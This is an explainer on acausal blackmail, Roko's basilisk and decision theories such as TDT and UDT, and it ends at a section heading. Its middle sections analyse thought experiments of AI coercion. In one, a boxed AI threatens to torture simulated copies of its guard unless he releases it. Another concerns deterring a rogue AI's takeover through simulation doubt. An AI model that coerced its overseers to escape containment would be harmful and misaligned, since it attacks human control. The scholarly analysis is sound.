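# Acausal blackmail and timeless decision theory: can a future AI coerce people who model it?

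## How a threat works, and what is odd about one from the future

Acausal blackmail is a threat that reaches its target only because the target predicts or models the agent making it. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. It became widely known through a July 2010 post on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Its author, under the name Roko, argued that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had foreseen it and had not helped create it. Readers called the argument Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing it supposedly put a person at risk.

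Suppose Anna imagines an AI that might exist in thirty years and would punish everyone who thought of it beforehand and did not help to build it. No such AI exists, and nobody has sent her a demand. Helping would cost her a good part of her savings. Does she now have a reason to help?

The future cannot affect the past, but that alone doesn't settle whether a future AI can coerce Anna. It bears directly on the AI's reasons for punishing her, and it affects her reasons for helping only through the AI's reasons. The difference is easier to see in ordinary threats, where both parties exist at the same time.

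### Threats, offers and warnings

A *threat* is a promise to harm someone unless they comply, where carrying out the harm would leave the *threatener* worse off. The *target* is the agent whose behavior the threatener wants to change. Writers on future AI also call this blackmail or extortion. They use "blackmail" more loosely than people do in ordinary speech, where a blackmailer often threatens to do something he has a right to do, such as report a real crime.

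Kiener's *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline for comparison. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article set the terms of the debate, distinguished what would normally happen from what morality requires. In his example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what would normally happen, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick used the baseline that the recipient prefers, here the moral one, so he counted the proposal as a threat. Critics objected that this made the distinction depend too much on the recipient's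 preferences.

Anna's case is easy to classify as a threat, because she neither expects an AI to hurt her nor deserves it. It would be harder to classify if the AI instead gave a splendid life to the people who helped and nothing to anyone else. That would look like an offer if Anna otherwise expected an ordinary old age, but like a threat if she expected any decent AI to share its gifts with everybody. Later attempts to distinguish threats from offers formally have had much the same problem.

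A forum post, *Extortion and trade negotiations*, defines clear cases of extortion by their payoffs. The threatener first chooses whether to make a threat. If he does, the victim can surrender or resist, and if she resists, he can carry out the threat or drop it. To count as extortion, surrender must be the best outcome for the threatener and worse for the victim than no threat. Carrying out the threat must also leave the threatener worse off than dropping it or never making it.

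That last requirement separates threats from warnings. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) uses "warning" for cases where the speaker would want to do the harmful thing anyway. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, while telling him that you will shoot is a threat. If the imagined AI simply enjoyed punishing people, Anna would face an ordinary danger that could be described without any unusual decision theory. The puzzle concerns an AI that would want to punish people only for the effect on people like her.

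### Why a target might not believe it

A small game from Schelling shows the difficulty. The target of the threat moves first. Without a threat, she picks the option that gives her 2 and the other player 1. He threatens to leave them both with 0 unless she picks differently. If she believes him, she gives in, because that gets her 1 instead of 0. If she doesn't believe him, she takes her preferred option, and he must choose between accepting 1 and carrying out the threat, which would leave him with 0. He prefers the 1, since the threat could only help him by changing her choice, and she has already made it.

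This is the problem of *credibility*. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, treats it as inherent in threats, because carrying them out would hurt the threatener or be irrational. He says the threatener can get around it by binding himself irrevocably, staking something he would lose by backing down, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, or appearing (or being) irrational. Schelling gives more physical examples, such as a driver who speeds up until he cannot stop, or a man who visibly wears explosives that would kill any assailant along with him. *Credible commitments* gives a Cold War example. American troops in Europe made it likely that the United States would fight a Soviet invasion even if it cared little for Europe, because it was unlikely to stand by while tens of thousands of its citizens died.

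Most of these devices rely on *precommitment*, which means binding oneself in advance to an act one may later have no reason to perform. The threatener acts before the target decides, and the target learns of this. Anna's AI cannot act before its target decides, so it cannot post a bond this year or throw away its own brakes, though the people who build it might try to do so for it.

A threat from the future also lacks communication. Schelling points out that the target must learn of both the threat and the commitment behind it. A kidnapper who cannot reach the family has no use for his hostage, and a target who makes herself unreachable may deter the threat altogether. She has to do this early, because being out of town does not help once a messenger is on his way with a threat that the other side can no longer withdraw. Anna receives no message, since she composed the demand herself, and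 she has to judge from her own reasoning whether any commitment lies behind it.

### Two conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes coercion as both a technique that one agent uses and a reason that another agent has for acting. The first agent has to work out whether making a threat is worthwhile, and the second whether to comply. A good deal of confusion about future AIs comes from considering only one of these calculations.

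**The target's condition.** Let *p* be the chance of punishment if Anna refuses, *q* the chance of punishment if she complies, *H* the harm and *C* the cost of complying. Refusing costs her *p* × *H* on average. Complying costs her *C* + *q* × *H*. So she has reason to comply when

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*.

Suppose the harm is 1,000 units and helping costs 50. If she puts the chance of punishment at 10% when she refuses and 2% when she helps, helping reduces her expected harm by 0.08 × 1,000 = 80 units, so she should help. If she thinks the AI is so erratic that helpers run a 7% risk, the reduction is only 30 units and she should keep her money. If the AI punishes everyone alike, she has no reason to help, however severe the punishment.

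Both chances already account for the chance that such an AI ever exists, so they may be tiny. The easy way to make the inequality hold anyway is to imagine a bigger harm. Schelling held that a threat is too large only when its size makes it less credible. This matters for Anna because she can imagine a punishment of any size, but imagining a larger one gives her no more reason to expect it.

**The threatener's condition.** A *policy* is a rule that says what to do after each possible observation. Consider the policy "punish anyone who foresaw me and refused". It pays the threatener when

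(rise in the chance of compliance that the policy produces) × (gain from compliance) > (expected cost of punishing).

Suppose a person like Anna would help with 5% probability if the AI had no such policy and with 25% probability if it had one. Her help is worth 10 to the AI, and it loses 2 if it punishes her. The policy increases the expected value of her help by 0.20 × 10 = 2. She still refuses with 75% probability, and the AI then has to punish her, so its expected loss from punishment is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The AI therefore gains 0.5 overall. If the policy had raised her chance of helping only to 10%, the AI would have gained 0.5 from her help and lost 1.8 from punishment, a net loss of 1.3.

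Whether the threat is credible depends on when the threatener does the calculation. Before Anna decides, the policy of punishing refusal may raise the chance that she complies. After she has refused, punishing her cannot raise that chance, so the first factor is zero and punishing her isn't worth even a small loss.

The conditions do not always hold together. A threatener who bluffs well can get compliance without ever carrying out a punishment, and a mistaken target may comply with a threatener who would never have acted. In Anna's case, though, the conditions are linked. By assumption, the AI's only motive for punishing is to influence people like her, so if she is reasoning well, her estimate of *p* must depend on whether the AI would see any gain in the policy. If it would not, *p* falls to near zero and she no longer has that reason to help.

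### Which way the influence runs

Schelling calls a threat a commitment to a strategy for second move, and says that it works only if the target moves first. A future AI meets that condition. Anna decides now, her emails and bank statements survive, and in thirty years the AI reads them and acts. Every step involves ordinary causation, so her refusal could lead to her punishment just as not paying a tax this year leads to a fine next year.

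Influence in the other direction, from the AI to Anna, is odd because she has long since helped or not helped when the AI decides whether to punish, and nothing it does can send a signal back to her. She responded to her picture of the AI, which she put together from books, forum posts and her own reasoning.

*Acausal* describes influence that works through one agent's prediction or model of another, with no causal signal from the second to the first. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Who's afraid of acausal trades* explains it as "no causal channel", direct or indirect. The word is used mostly for *acausal trade*, a mutually beneficial exchange between agents who only predict each other. LessWrong's wiki entry *Acausal trade* describes two agents who are too separated to interact and so cannot rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. It also describes an asymmetrical version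 in which one agent is in the other's future.

Anna and her AI fit the asymmetrical version. Their case is only half acausal, because she can affect the AI and it can retaliate against her. A forum post with the same title, *Acausal Trade*, draws a related distinction between a copy of oneself in the next room, with whom one will interact after both have chosen, and a copy in another universe, with whom one will not. Only the second case is "fully" acausal. Anna's case is closer to the first. The only causal link missing is one from the AI's choice to hers.

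### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists have long asked whether a choice can bear on an earlier prediction of it. Nozick published the standard example in 1969 and named it Newcomb's problem, after the physicist William Newcomb. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version with a predictor who has been right 99% of the time. A player may take an opaque box alone, or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has already made her prediction and left when the player chooses.

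| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the player should choose the act she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. Taking one box is evidence that the $1,000,000 is there, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is evidence that it is not there, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She should therefore take one box, and with these prizes the same holds for any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time.

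Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), she should choose the act with the best causal consequences. Her choice cannot change what is in the box. Whatever probability she assigns to its being full, that probability is the same for both acts, so taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more. A CDT player therefore takes both, and typically gets $1,000.

One-boxers argue that taking one box is rational because people who do so end up richer. Defenders of CDT reply that the problem rewards irrationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Some of them concede that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the prediction, but hold that actually taking one box later is still irrational. Horwich argued in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions from familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute.

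In this case, the AI is the player and Anna is the predictor. She predicts what it will do, and she helps or refuses accordingly. For the AI, punishing is like leaving the $1,000 behind, because it gives up something certain that it could have kept. A CDT agent will not do that, since Anna has already made her decision. EDT does not obviously help the blackmailer either. The player in Newcomb's problem has not yet looked inside the box, but the AI has read the records and knows that Anna refused, so punishing her is no longer evidence that she helped. A blackmailing AI would need a theory that lets it choose as though her prediction were still open. Some readers thought that timeless and updateless decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Wei Dai developed around 2009 and 2010, supplied one.

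Yudkowsky and Soares use two calculators to explain how a prediction could depend on a choice without any signal between them. Two working calculators will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one display can be fairly sure what the other shows, because both compute the same sum. Similarly, a good enough predictor has a working model of the player's reasoning, so her prediction matches the player's choice because both come from the same reasoning. Correlation alone does not create this dependence. In their contrasting example, an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Smoking is then a sign of cancer, but the lesion contains no model of the smoker's reasoning, so giving up cigarettes would not help.

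So the AI's choice could affect Anna's only to the extent that her picture of the AI works like the second calculator. She would have to picture a punishing AI if the real one will punish, and a harmless one if it will not. If she would picture a punishing AI either way, the real AI's policy does not make her any more likely to comply.

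## 2004 to early 2010: threats against copies of a person

Anna is unsure what a future AI would do, but she is sure who she is and what year it is. In an older kind of threat, the threatener makes the target unsure who she is by copying her, and she gives in because she might be the copy. Her doubt is an example of *self-locating uncertainty*, which means not knowing which of several indistinguishable people you are.

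### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The philosopher Adam Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), imagines a villain on the moon who is about to destroy the Earth. His battlestation is impregnable, so the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message. The Force says it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are exactly like Dr. Evil's, including reading this message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise, it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

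The threat is only against Dup, so Dr. Evil may feel that it doesn't concern him, but Dup mistakenly thinks the same. Elga concludes that whoever reads the message should be unsure which of the two he is, and should surrender because his plans are not worth the risk of torture.

Elga argues that Dr. Evil can trust his memories of growing up as Dr. Evil as a record of Dr. Evil's life, but can't use them to tell whether he is Dr. Evil. Elga compares him to O'Leary, a man locked in the trunk of his car, who knows that he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, having forgotten the earlier waking. When O'Leary wakes and remembers no earlier waking, he can't conclude that it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either.

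Elga defends a principle of *indifference*, under which two situations deserve equal credence (degree of belief) if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike from the inside. Dr. Evil knows that his world contains both men, so he should think it 50% likely that he is Dup. The principle does not require an ordinary person to think it 50% likely that she is a brain in a vat, because that would be a different possible world from the one she believes in.

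### The case for even odds, and against

Elga's argument uses a man named Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss has no effect on the duplication. In the morning, Al and the duplicate wake up in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about what Al should then believe:

- His credence in heads should be 10%.
- If he learned that he was Al, it should still be 10%.
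- If he learned that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al, *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it should still be 10%.

The last two claims can both hold only if "tails, and I am Al" is as likely as "tails, and I am the duplicate". Tails has a probability of 90%, so each gets 45%. "Heads, and I am Al" must then get 5% to make heads 10% likely given that he is Al. This leaves 5% for "heads, and I am the duplicate". The probability that he is Al is therefore 45% + 5% = 50%.

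The last claim is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a variant in which only Al wakes up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes up if it lands tails. Al knew beforehand that somebody would wake up feeling like this either way, so Elga says that waking up gives him no evidence about the coin. If Al could simply trust his memories, whoever woke up would conclude that he was Al and that the coin had landed heads, even though the coin lands heads only one time in ten.

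Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) reply that this reasoning is circular, because Elga's treatment of the variant relies on an assumption that only indifference could justify. Suppose Al starts out 90% confident that he is Al. He then gives 9% credence to "heads, and I am Al" and 9% to "tails, and I am the duplicate". If he learns that one of these is true, his credence in heads should rise to 50%, whereas Elga would say that he has learned nothing about the coin.

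In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. A person faces risk when he knows the chances, as with a fair coin, and uncertainty when he doesn't. Dr. Evil knows there are two men, but no lottery assigned him to one of the two bodies, so he faces uncertainty. Weatherson also argues that indifference principles tend to become incoherent in some paradoxical cases, and that Elga's concept of evidence causes further problems.

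Dr. Evil may still have reason to surrender even if he rejects exactly even odds. Suppose surrendering would be a tenth as bad for him as torture if he is the real Dr. Evil, and harmless to him if he is Dup. He should then surrender if he thinks it more than about 9% likely that he is Dup. To justify holding out, he would have to be nearly certain that he is the real Dr. Evil, or deny that he can assign a probability at all.

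### The AI in a box

In February 2010, Stuart Armstrong posted a similar story on LessWrong, called "The AI in a box boxes you". Dave is guarding an AI that its makers have confined to a computer, where it can communicate only by text. After failing to persuade him to release it, the AI says that if he refuses, it will create several million conscious copies of him. It will start the copies in the situation he was in five minutes ago, let them relive the conversation, and torture each one that refuses for a thousand subjective years. Then it asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box.

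If there are *N* copies and Dave applies indifference, his credence that he is a copy is *N*/(*N* + 1), which is 50% for one copy and 99.9999% for a million.

Let *H* be the harm of the torture and *C* the harm of releasing the AI. Refusing hurts Dave only if he is a copy, so its expected cost is *H* × *N*/(*N* + 1). Pressing the release button frees the AI only if he is the original, so its expected cost is *C*/(*N* + 1). He should surrender when

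*N* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose the torture is worth 1,000 units and releasing the AI would be a hundred times worse.

| Copies | Credence that Dave is a copy | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 500 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 99% | 990 | 990 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 1,000 | 0.1 |

Dave should refuse if there is only one copy and surrender if there are more than a hundred. Dr. Evil surrenders even if there is only one copy because he cares more about avoiding torture than about his plans, so for him *H* is greater than *C*.

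The bottom row looks suspicious because every Dave who follows this calculation presses the button expecting almost no damage, but the original Dave follows it too, so the AI is certain to get out.

The mistake, if it is one, comes from CDT, under which Dave considers only what his own button press causes. Under EDT, his choice is also evidence about what the others choose. If he presses, the original almost certainly presses too, so pressing means losing the full 100,000 units whether he is the original or a copy. Refusing means losing at most 1,000, so he should refuse however many copies there are. This assumes that he cares about his own pain and the world, but not about the other copies' pain. If he cares about their pain as much as his own, refusing when there are a million copies means losing about a billion units, so he should press.

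### Could Dave be a copy?

Several LessWrong readers doubted that the AI could reconstruct a mind from a short text conversation. Others answered that this should not reassure Dave, since a copy with invented memories could not tell that they differed from the original's. But indifference does not support that answer, because it applies only to people in the same world whose experiences match. If the AI can only make bad copies, nobody else in Dave's world shares his present experience. The idea that his whole past is invented is then an ordinary skeptical hypothesis, and Elga says we may reasonably give such hypotheses very little credence.

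The copies must also be conscious. Elga's Dup is a physical duplicate, while Armstrong's copies are programs. If no program can have experiences, Dave can tell from his own experiences that he is not one of the copies. Armstrong avoids this problem by stipulating that the copies are conscious, but Dave has only the AI's word for it.

Dave can't rule out being a copy just because the copies would be created later. One reader argued that he could, since the AI was still waiting for an answer and so hadn't created any copies yet. But a copy reliving the conversation would also see the AI waiting, and O'Leary's case shows that indifference applies across times too.

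More importantly, the AI will create the copies only if the original refuses. An exact copy would give the same answer as the original, so every copy refuses. If Dave surrenders, he must therefore have been the original, and he was never in danger. He can use indifference to divide his credence if the original refused, but not to determine how likely it is that the original refused. The AI could avoid this complication by creating the copies before it made the threat, as the Philosophy Defense Force did.

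Dave can also switch the machine off, which would stop any copies running on it. One reader suggested that the AI could get around this by committing to torture him later if it escaped some other way. Dave would then have to worry about a future AI even though the present one is still harmless.

All of this assumes that the AI would carry out its threat. The threat has the usual credibility problem, and the original person could not even check whether the AI had tortured anyone. Both stories deal with this by assumption. The Force never misleads anyone, and Armstrong also asks readers to consider an AI that is trustworthy by design.

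### Is a simulation of Dave still Dave?

Elga's argument does not require Dup to be Dr. Evil. Dup's memories of growing up as a young mastermind are misleading, because those things happened to somebody else. Dr. Evil could be completely indifferent to his duplicate and still surrender, because he might be the duplicate himself.

Whether the copies are Dave matters if he somehow knows that he is the original. On one view, a person survives wherever his memories and character continue, so each copy would have a claim to be Dave, and he might have a selfish reason to protect them. But two copies who go on to have different experiences are two different people, so they can't both be identical to him. On another view, a person is a particular living body, and the copies are other people who remember his life.

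Dave may still want to protect them, because torturing millions of conscious strangers would be terrible. The AI would be using them as hostages in the ordinary sense. Even if he had no doubt about who he was, Dave would have to weigh their suffering against everything a hostile AI might do to everyone else.

### Inviting the threat

An AI that can copy Dave accurately can also predict his answer. Several readers said that they would always switch the machine off, so an AI able to simulate them would predict that a threat would fail. If the AI predicts that someone will give in, it has a reason to threaten them. Refusing helps Dave only if the AI uses its prediction to decide whether to threaten him. An AI that had committed itself to threatening everybody would threaten him anyway. Later writers developed the readers' reply into a general policy of refusing blackmail.

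Elga was also uneasy about his conclusion because it implied that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each with experiences matching his own and each facing torture if it *surrendered*. If he had 200 of these brains when the Force made its one duplicate, then out of 202 indistinguishable minds, one would suffer for refusing and 200 for surrendering, so he should refuse. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions.

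One of Armstrong's readers proposed a friendlier version. People could promise that if they ever build a safe superintelligence, they will have it simulate many copies of Dave, the gatekeeper, and reward those who refuse to release the AI. Dave would then be more likely to be in one of these simulations than in one of the AI's.

### Threatening the AI instead

Rolf Nelson had already proposed using the same kind of doubt against a dangerous AI. On his blog, which includes the note *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he asks how people could persuade a rogue AI to let them live when they have no power over it. They might be able to convince it that it could be in a simulation controlled by a friend of theirs, who will reward or punish it according to how it treats them. Nelson admits that neither he nor his readers would accept such an argument, but he thinks an AI might.

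In his example, Alice and Bob toss a coin to decide who will build an AI. Alice would build a friendly one, while Bob would build a ruthless one by mistake. Before the toss, Alice publicly promises that if she wins, her AI will create a copy of Bob's, give it the observations it would have had if Bob had won, and shut it down unless it treats people decently. If Bob wins, his AI can't tell whether it is the real one or the copy.

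Nelson assigns Bob's AI a value of 1 for a ruthless takeover and 0.999 for one that leaves people reasonably free. Let *s* be the probability the AI gives to Alice having won. Ruthlessness then has an expected value of 1 − *s*, because a ruthless copy gets nothing, while restraint is worth 0.999 whoever won. So the AI should restrain itself if *s* is above 0.001. Such a small probability is enough because Alice asks for very little, whereas Armstrong's AI asks Dave to risk everything.

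Elga's principle can't determine this probability, because "Alice won" and "Bob won" are different possible worlds. Nelson instead assumes an AI based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which assigns higher probability to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express. Each additional bit halves the probability. The simulation hypothesis can therefore take about ten more bits to express than the competing hypothesis and still deter the AI, since 2 to the power of 10 is roughly 1,000.

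If Bob wins, Alice's AI never exists. Bob's AI would have read Alice's promise in the ordinary way, but it would be restraining itself because of a punisher that would have existed only if Bob had lost.

Nelson listed several ways the plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered that it might be in a simulation, or its programmers might have built in the belief that its world is real. It might care only about things outside any simulation. It might also make many copies of itself, as in Elga's brain race. He thought the plan would probably fail but might be worth trying given the stakes.

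A LessWrong commenter later suggested that, before looking at the outside world, the AI could modify itself so that it couldn't understand such threats. Schelling's target uses the same defense by leaving town before the messenger sets out. The defense would fail if Alice's AI punished the copy anyway, and an AI that foresaw this might decide not to modify itself.

Nelson came across Elga's paper in December 2007 and noted the similarity. He guessed that Elga would not actually surrender, but admitted that nobody could test this. The later paper *Message to Any Future AI* includes "Rolf Nelson's attack" among its arguments that an AI should suspect it is in a simulation testing how it treats humans.

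### A threat without copies

Roko's argument of July 2010 does not require the target to suspect that she is a simulation. Anna can be certain that she is a living woman, thirty years before the AI exists, and still fear that it will punish her when she is old. Popular accounts often merge Roko's argument with the threat against copies. For example, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (June 2014), a post on the website MetaFilter, warned newcomers that reading about the basilisk might have put "(a perfect future simulation of) you" in danger.

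The threat could still involve a simulation if Anna died before the AI existed and it recreated her to punish her. She would then have to decide whether the recreated woman would be her, or at least someone whose suffering she cared about. In Elga's and Armstrong's cases, she would have a reason to give in even if the simulated woman were a stranger, because she might already be that stranger.

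## 2009 to 2010: timeless and updateless decision theory

Neither CDT nor EDT gives Roko's AI a reason to punish Anna once she has refused. In 2009 and early 2010, writers on LessWrong developed two theories that can give an agent a reason to keep a burdensome commitment even when it is too late to influence anyone. The writers were thinking mostly of Newcomb's problem, cooperation and promises.

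Yudkowsky had mentioned a *timeless decision theory* (TDT) on the forum without publishing it. Wei Dai thought it unlikely that he would publish it soon, so in August 2009 he posted his own theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Readers came to call it *updateless decision theory* (UDT). Within days, Yudkowsky posted a short summary of his theory, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Under TDT, an agent should choose "as though controlling the logical output" of the abstract computation behind the choice. A year later, Yudkowsky (2010) argued for the theory at book length in *Timeless Decision Theory*.

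### What TDT was meant to fix

Yudkowsky thinks that CDT and EDT each fail on a different kind of problem. CDT fails on Newcomb's problem, where its followers typically leave with $1,000. He invents a case called Newcomb's Soda to show where EDT fails.

A woman in a clinical trial drinks one of two sodas without knowing which. The Chocolate Soda causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the Vanilla Soda causes a desire for vanilla. She then chooses between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. Everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda will get $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will get $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda.

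Under EDT, she should eat chocolate because it is better news. The expected value is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 for chocolate and 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000 for vanilla. But she has already swallowed the soda, and no predictor has studied her reasoning, so eating chocolate just loses her $1,000.

Yudkowsky points out that followers of both CDT and EDT would like to bind themselves in advance. A CDT player would resolve to take one box before the predictor makes her prediction, and an EDT subject would resolve to eat vanilla before the trial assigns the sodas, since a choice made that early is no evidence about which soda she will get. But a person who makes the same choice on the spot does exactly as well as one who resolved to make it earlier, so Yudkowsky concludes that a good decision theory should make the resolution unnecessary.

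A defender of CDT can reply that only the early resolution causes the predictor to fill the box. Yudkowsky accepts that this is the root of the dispute, but answers that an agent should judge decisions by the outcomes people get from them. Schelling's and Ellsberg's threateners had to bind themselves with some outside device. Whichever side is right, an agent that honors commitments without such a device could also make threats that way.

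### How TDT works

Yudkowsky builds TDT on causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In his version of the calculator example, one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected every transistor in both but has not worked out the answer. Someone reliable tells her the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and she thinks each is equally likely.

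In an ordinary causal diagram, the calculators are alike because the same factory made them. Once the observer knows the full internal state of both, the diagram treats her remaining uncertainty about the two screens as independent. If she gives each screen a 50% chance of showing 669186, she would then give a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% to both showing it. The right figure is 50%, because the screens will show the same number. Yudkowsky therefore adds a point to the diagram for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. The point represents the observer's uncertainty about arithmetic, not a physical cause, and inspecting the hardware would not remove that uncertainty.

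He treats a decision in the same way. A TDT agent goes through four steps:

1. She represents her decision as the output of an abstract computation, the one that leads from her beliefs and preferences to an act.
2. She supposes that this computation outputs the first option.
3. She lets every copy of the computation, and every accurate prediction of it, change to match. She leaves everything else that does not depend on the output as it was, and works out the ordinary causal consequences.
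4. She does the same for each other option and picks the one with the best result.

The third step relies on *logical dependence*, the link between two systems that compute, or accurately predict, the same function. The player in Newcomb's problem should take one box because the prediction depends on her computation. In Newcomb's Soda, the drink does not depend on the subject's computation, so she should eat vanilla.

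The predictor doesn't have to run an exact copy of the player. Yudkowsky points out that a fast computation can reliably give the same answer as a slow one, as when the young Gauss found that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5050 without adding them one by one. He also imagines a predictor who simulates a player named Andy a million times, in rooms with walls of every color except the green of the real room. If 99.9% of the simulated Andys take one box, she can be fairly sure that the real Andy will too, because he has no reason to care about the color.

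### The prisoner's dilemma against a twin

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. Suppose that Clara plays it once against an exact copy of herself for these prizes:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Clara cooperates | $3 each | Clara $0, twin $5 |
| Clara defects | Clara $5, twin $0 | $1 each |

Under CDT, Clara treats her twin's choice as fixed. Defecting gets her $5 instead of $3 if the twin cooperates, and $1 instead of $0 if the twin defects, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and they get $1 each.

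Under TDT, Clara first supposes that her computation outputs "cooperate". Her twin runs the same computation and also cooperates, so she gets $3. She then supposes that it outputs "defect", so both defect and she gets $1. She should therefore cooperate. Yudkowsky presents this as a formal version of what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. EDT also favors cooperation here, because Clara's choice is strong evidence about her twin's.

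Cooperating can still be better for Clara if her twin is imperfect. Let *r* be the probability that the other player's choice will match hers, whichever choice she makes. Cooperating is worth 3*r* to her on average, and defecting is worth *r* + 5(1 − *r*), so cooperating is better when *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Clara can use this argument only if she has good reason to think that the other player's choice depends on the same computation as her own. The other player must think so too, because if he believes he is facing a stranger, he is solving a different problem and may reach a different answer. If he is generous and would cooperate with anybody, his choice stays the same in the third step whatever Clara does, so under TDT she should defect and take the $5.

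Two players may still defect even if both had good teachers in decision theory. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes two people who each design an AI and receive whatever it scores in a series of tests. The last test is a single prisoner's dilemma between the two AIs. If the designers think that people should defect in a one-shot game, each will want her AI to defect in that test, even if she has to add an exception to a program that otherwise follows timeless decision theory. Neither AI can see the other's source code, so neither can tell whether the other has such an exception.

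### From acts to policies

Dai's theory starts with an AI that knows its own source code, *S*. It has received an input *X*, which includes all its memories and sensory data, and must produce an output *Y*. Dai treats the universe as a program that runs *S* inside it. For each possible *Y*, the AI works out how the universe would unfold if *S* returned *Y* whenever it received *X*. If it doesn't know which program describes its universe, it considers several, weighted by how probable they are or how much it cares about them. It then chooses the output with the highest expected utility.

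So far this resembles TDT, but Dai's AI uses what it has learned differently. An ordinary reasoner who sees a coin land tails stops considering the worlds where it landed heads, but Dai's AI keeps every world at its original weight and ignores only those that its output cannot affect.

An updateless AI can still learn from experience. Dai gives the example of an AI that must predict each draw from an urn of five red balls and five white ones. After one red ball, it does best across all possible orders by giving red a probability of 4/9, the same answer as ordinary updating.

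His first version picked the best output for the one input that the AI had received. That can fail when copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose two copies see the numbers 1 and 2 respectively, and both win a prize if they press different buttons. A copy that considers only what to do on seeing 1 has no basis for preferring either button. A policy such as "left on 1, right on 2" wins every time. Dai fixed the problem in February 2010 by having the agent choose a complete policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as

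EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*).

Here *f* is a policy, *E* is a possible history of the world, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the agent follows the policy, and *U*(*E*) is the history's value. The agent finds the policy with the highest total before receiving any input. When it receives an input, it looks up the action the policy assigns to that input.

### Counterfactual mugging

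The standard example for UDT predates the theory. Vladimir Nesov described it on LessWrong in March 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest being who predicts people extremely well, tells a woman that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if she was someone who would have paid after tails.

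Under CDT, she should refuse, because the coin has landed and paying gets her nothing. EDT gives the same answer, because she already knows that she is in the world without the $10,000. TDT does too if she updates on the coin first, because her decision then affects only whether she keeps her $100.

Under UDT, she compares policies from before the toss:

| Policy | Tails | Heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
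| Pay if asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

She should therefore pay. Paying has the higher average payoff whenever Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time.

The table uses a probability of 0.5 for heads even though she knows that the coin landed tails. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* explains that this was the probability before Omega reported the result. Anyone who hears about the problem before meeting Omega would want to be a person who pays. The disagreement is about whether she should still pay when she knows that the $10,000 will never come. Nesov grants that nothing else in reality will go differently if she keeps her money.

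A symmetrical version makes refusing look worse. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the woman would have paid had it landed the other way. She is certain to gain $9,900 if she always pays and to gain nothing if she never does. But this does not fully settle the original case, where half of the people who pay end up poorer.

The answer also depends on which predictors she expects to meet. Another being might give $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If she had thought the two beings equally likely from the start, paying Omega would be a bad policy. UDT requires a prior over such possibilities but doesn't supply one.

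### Parfit's hitchhiker

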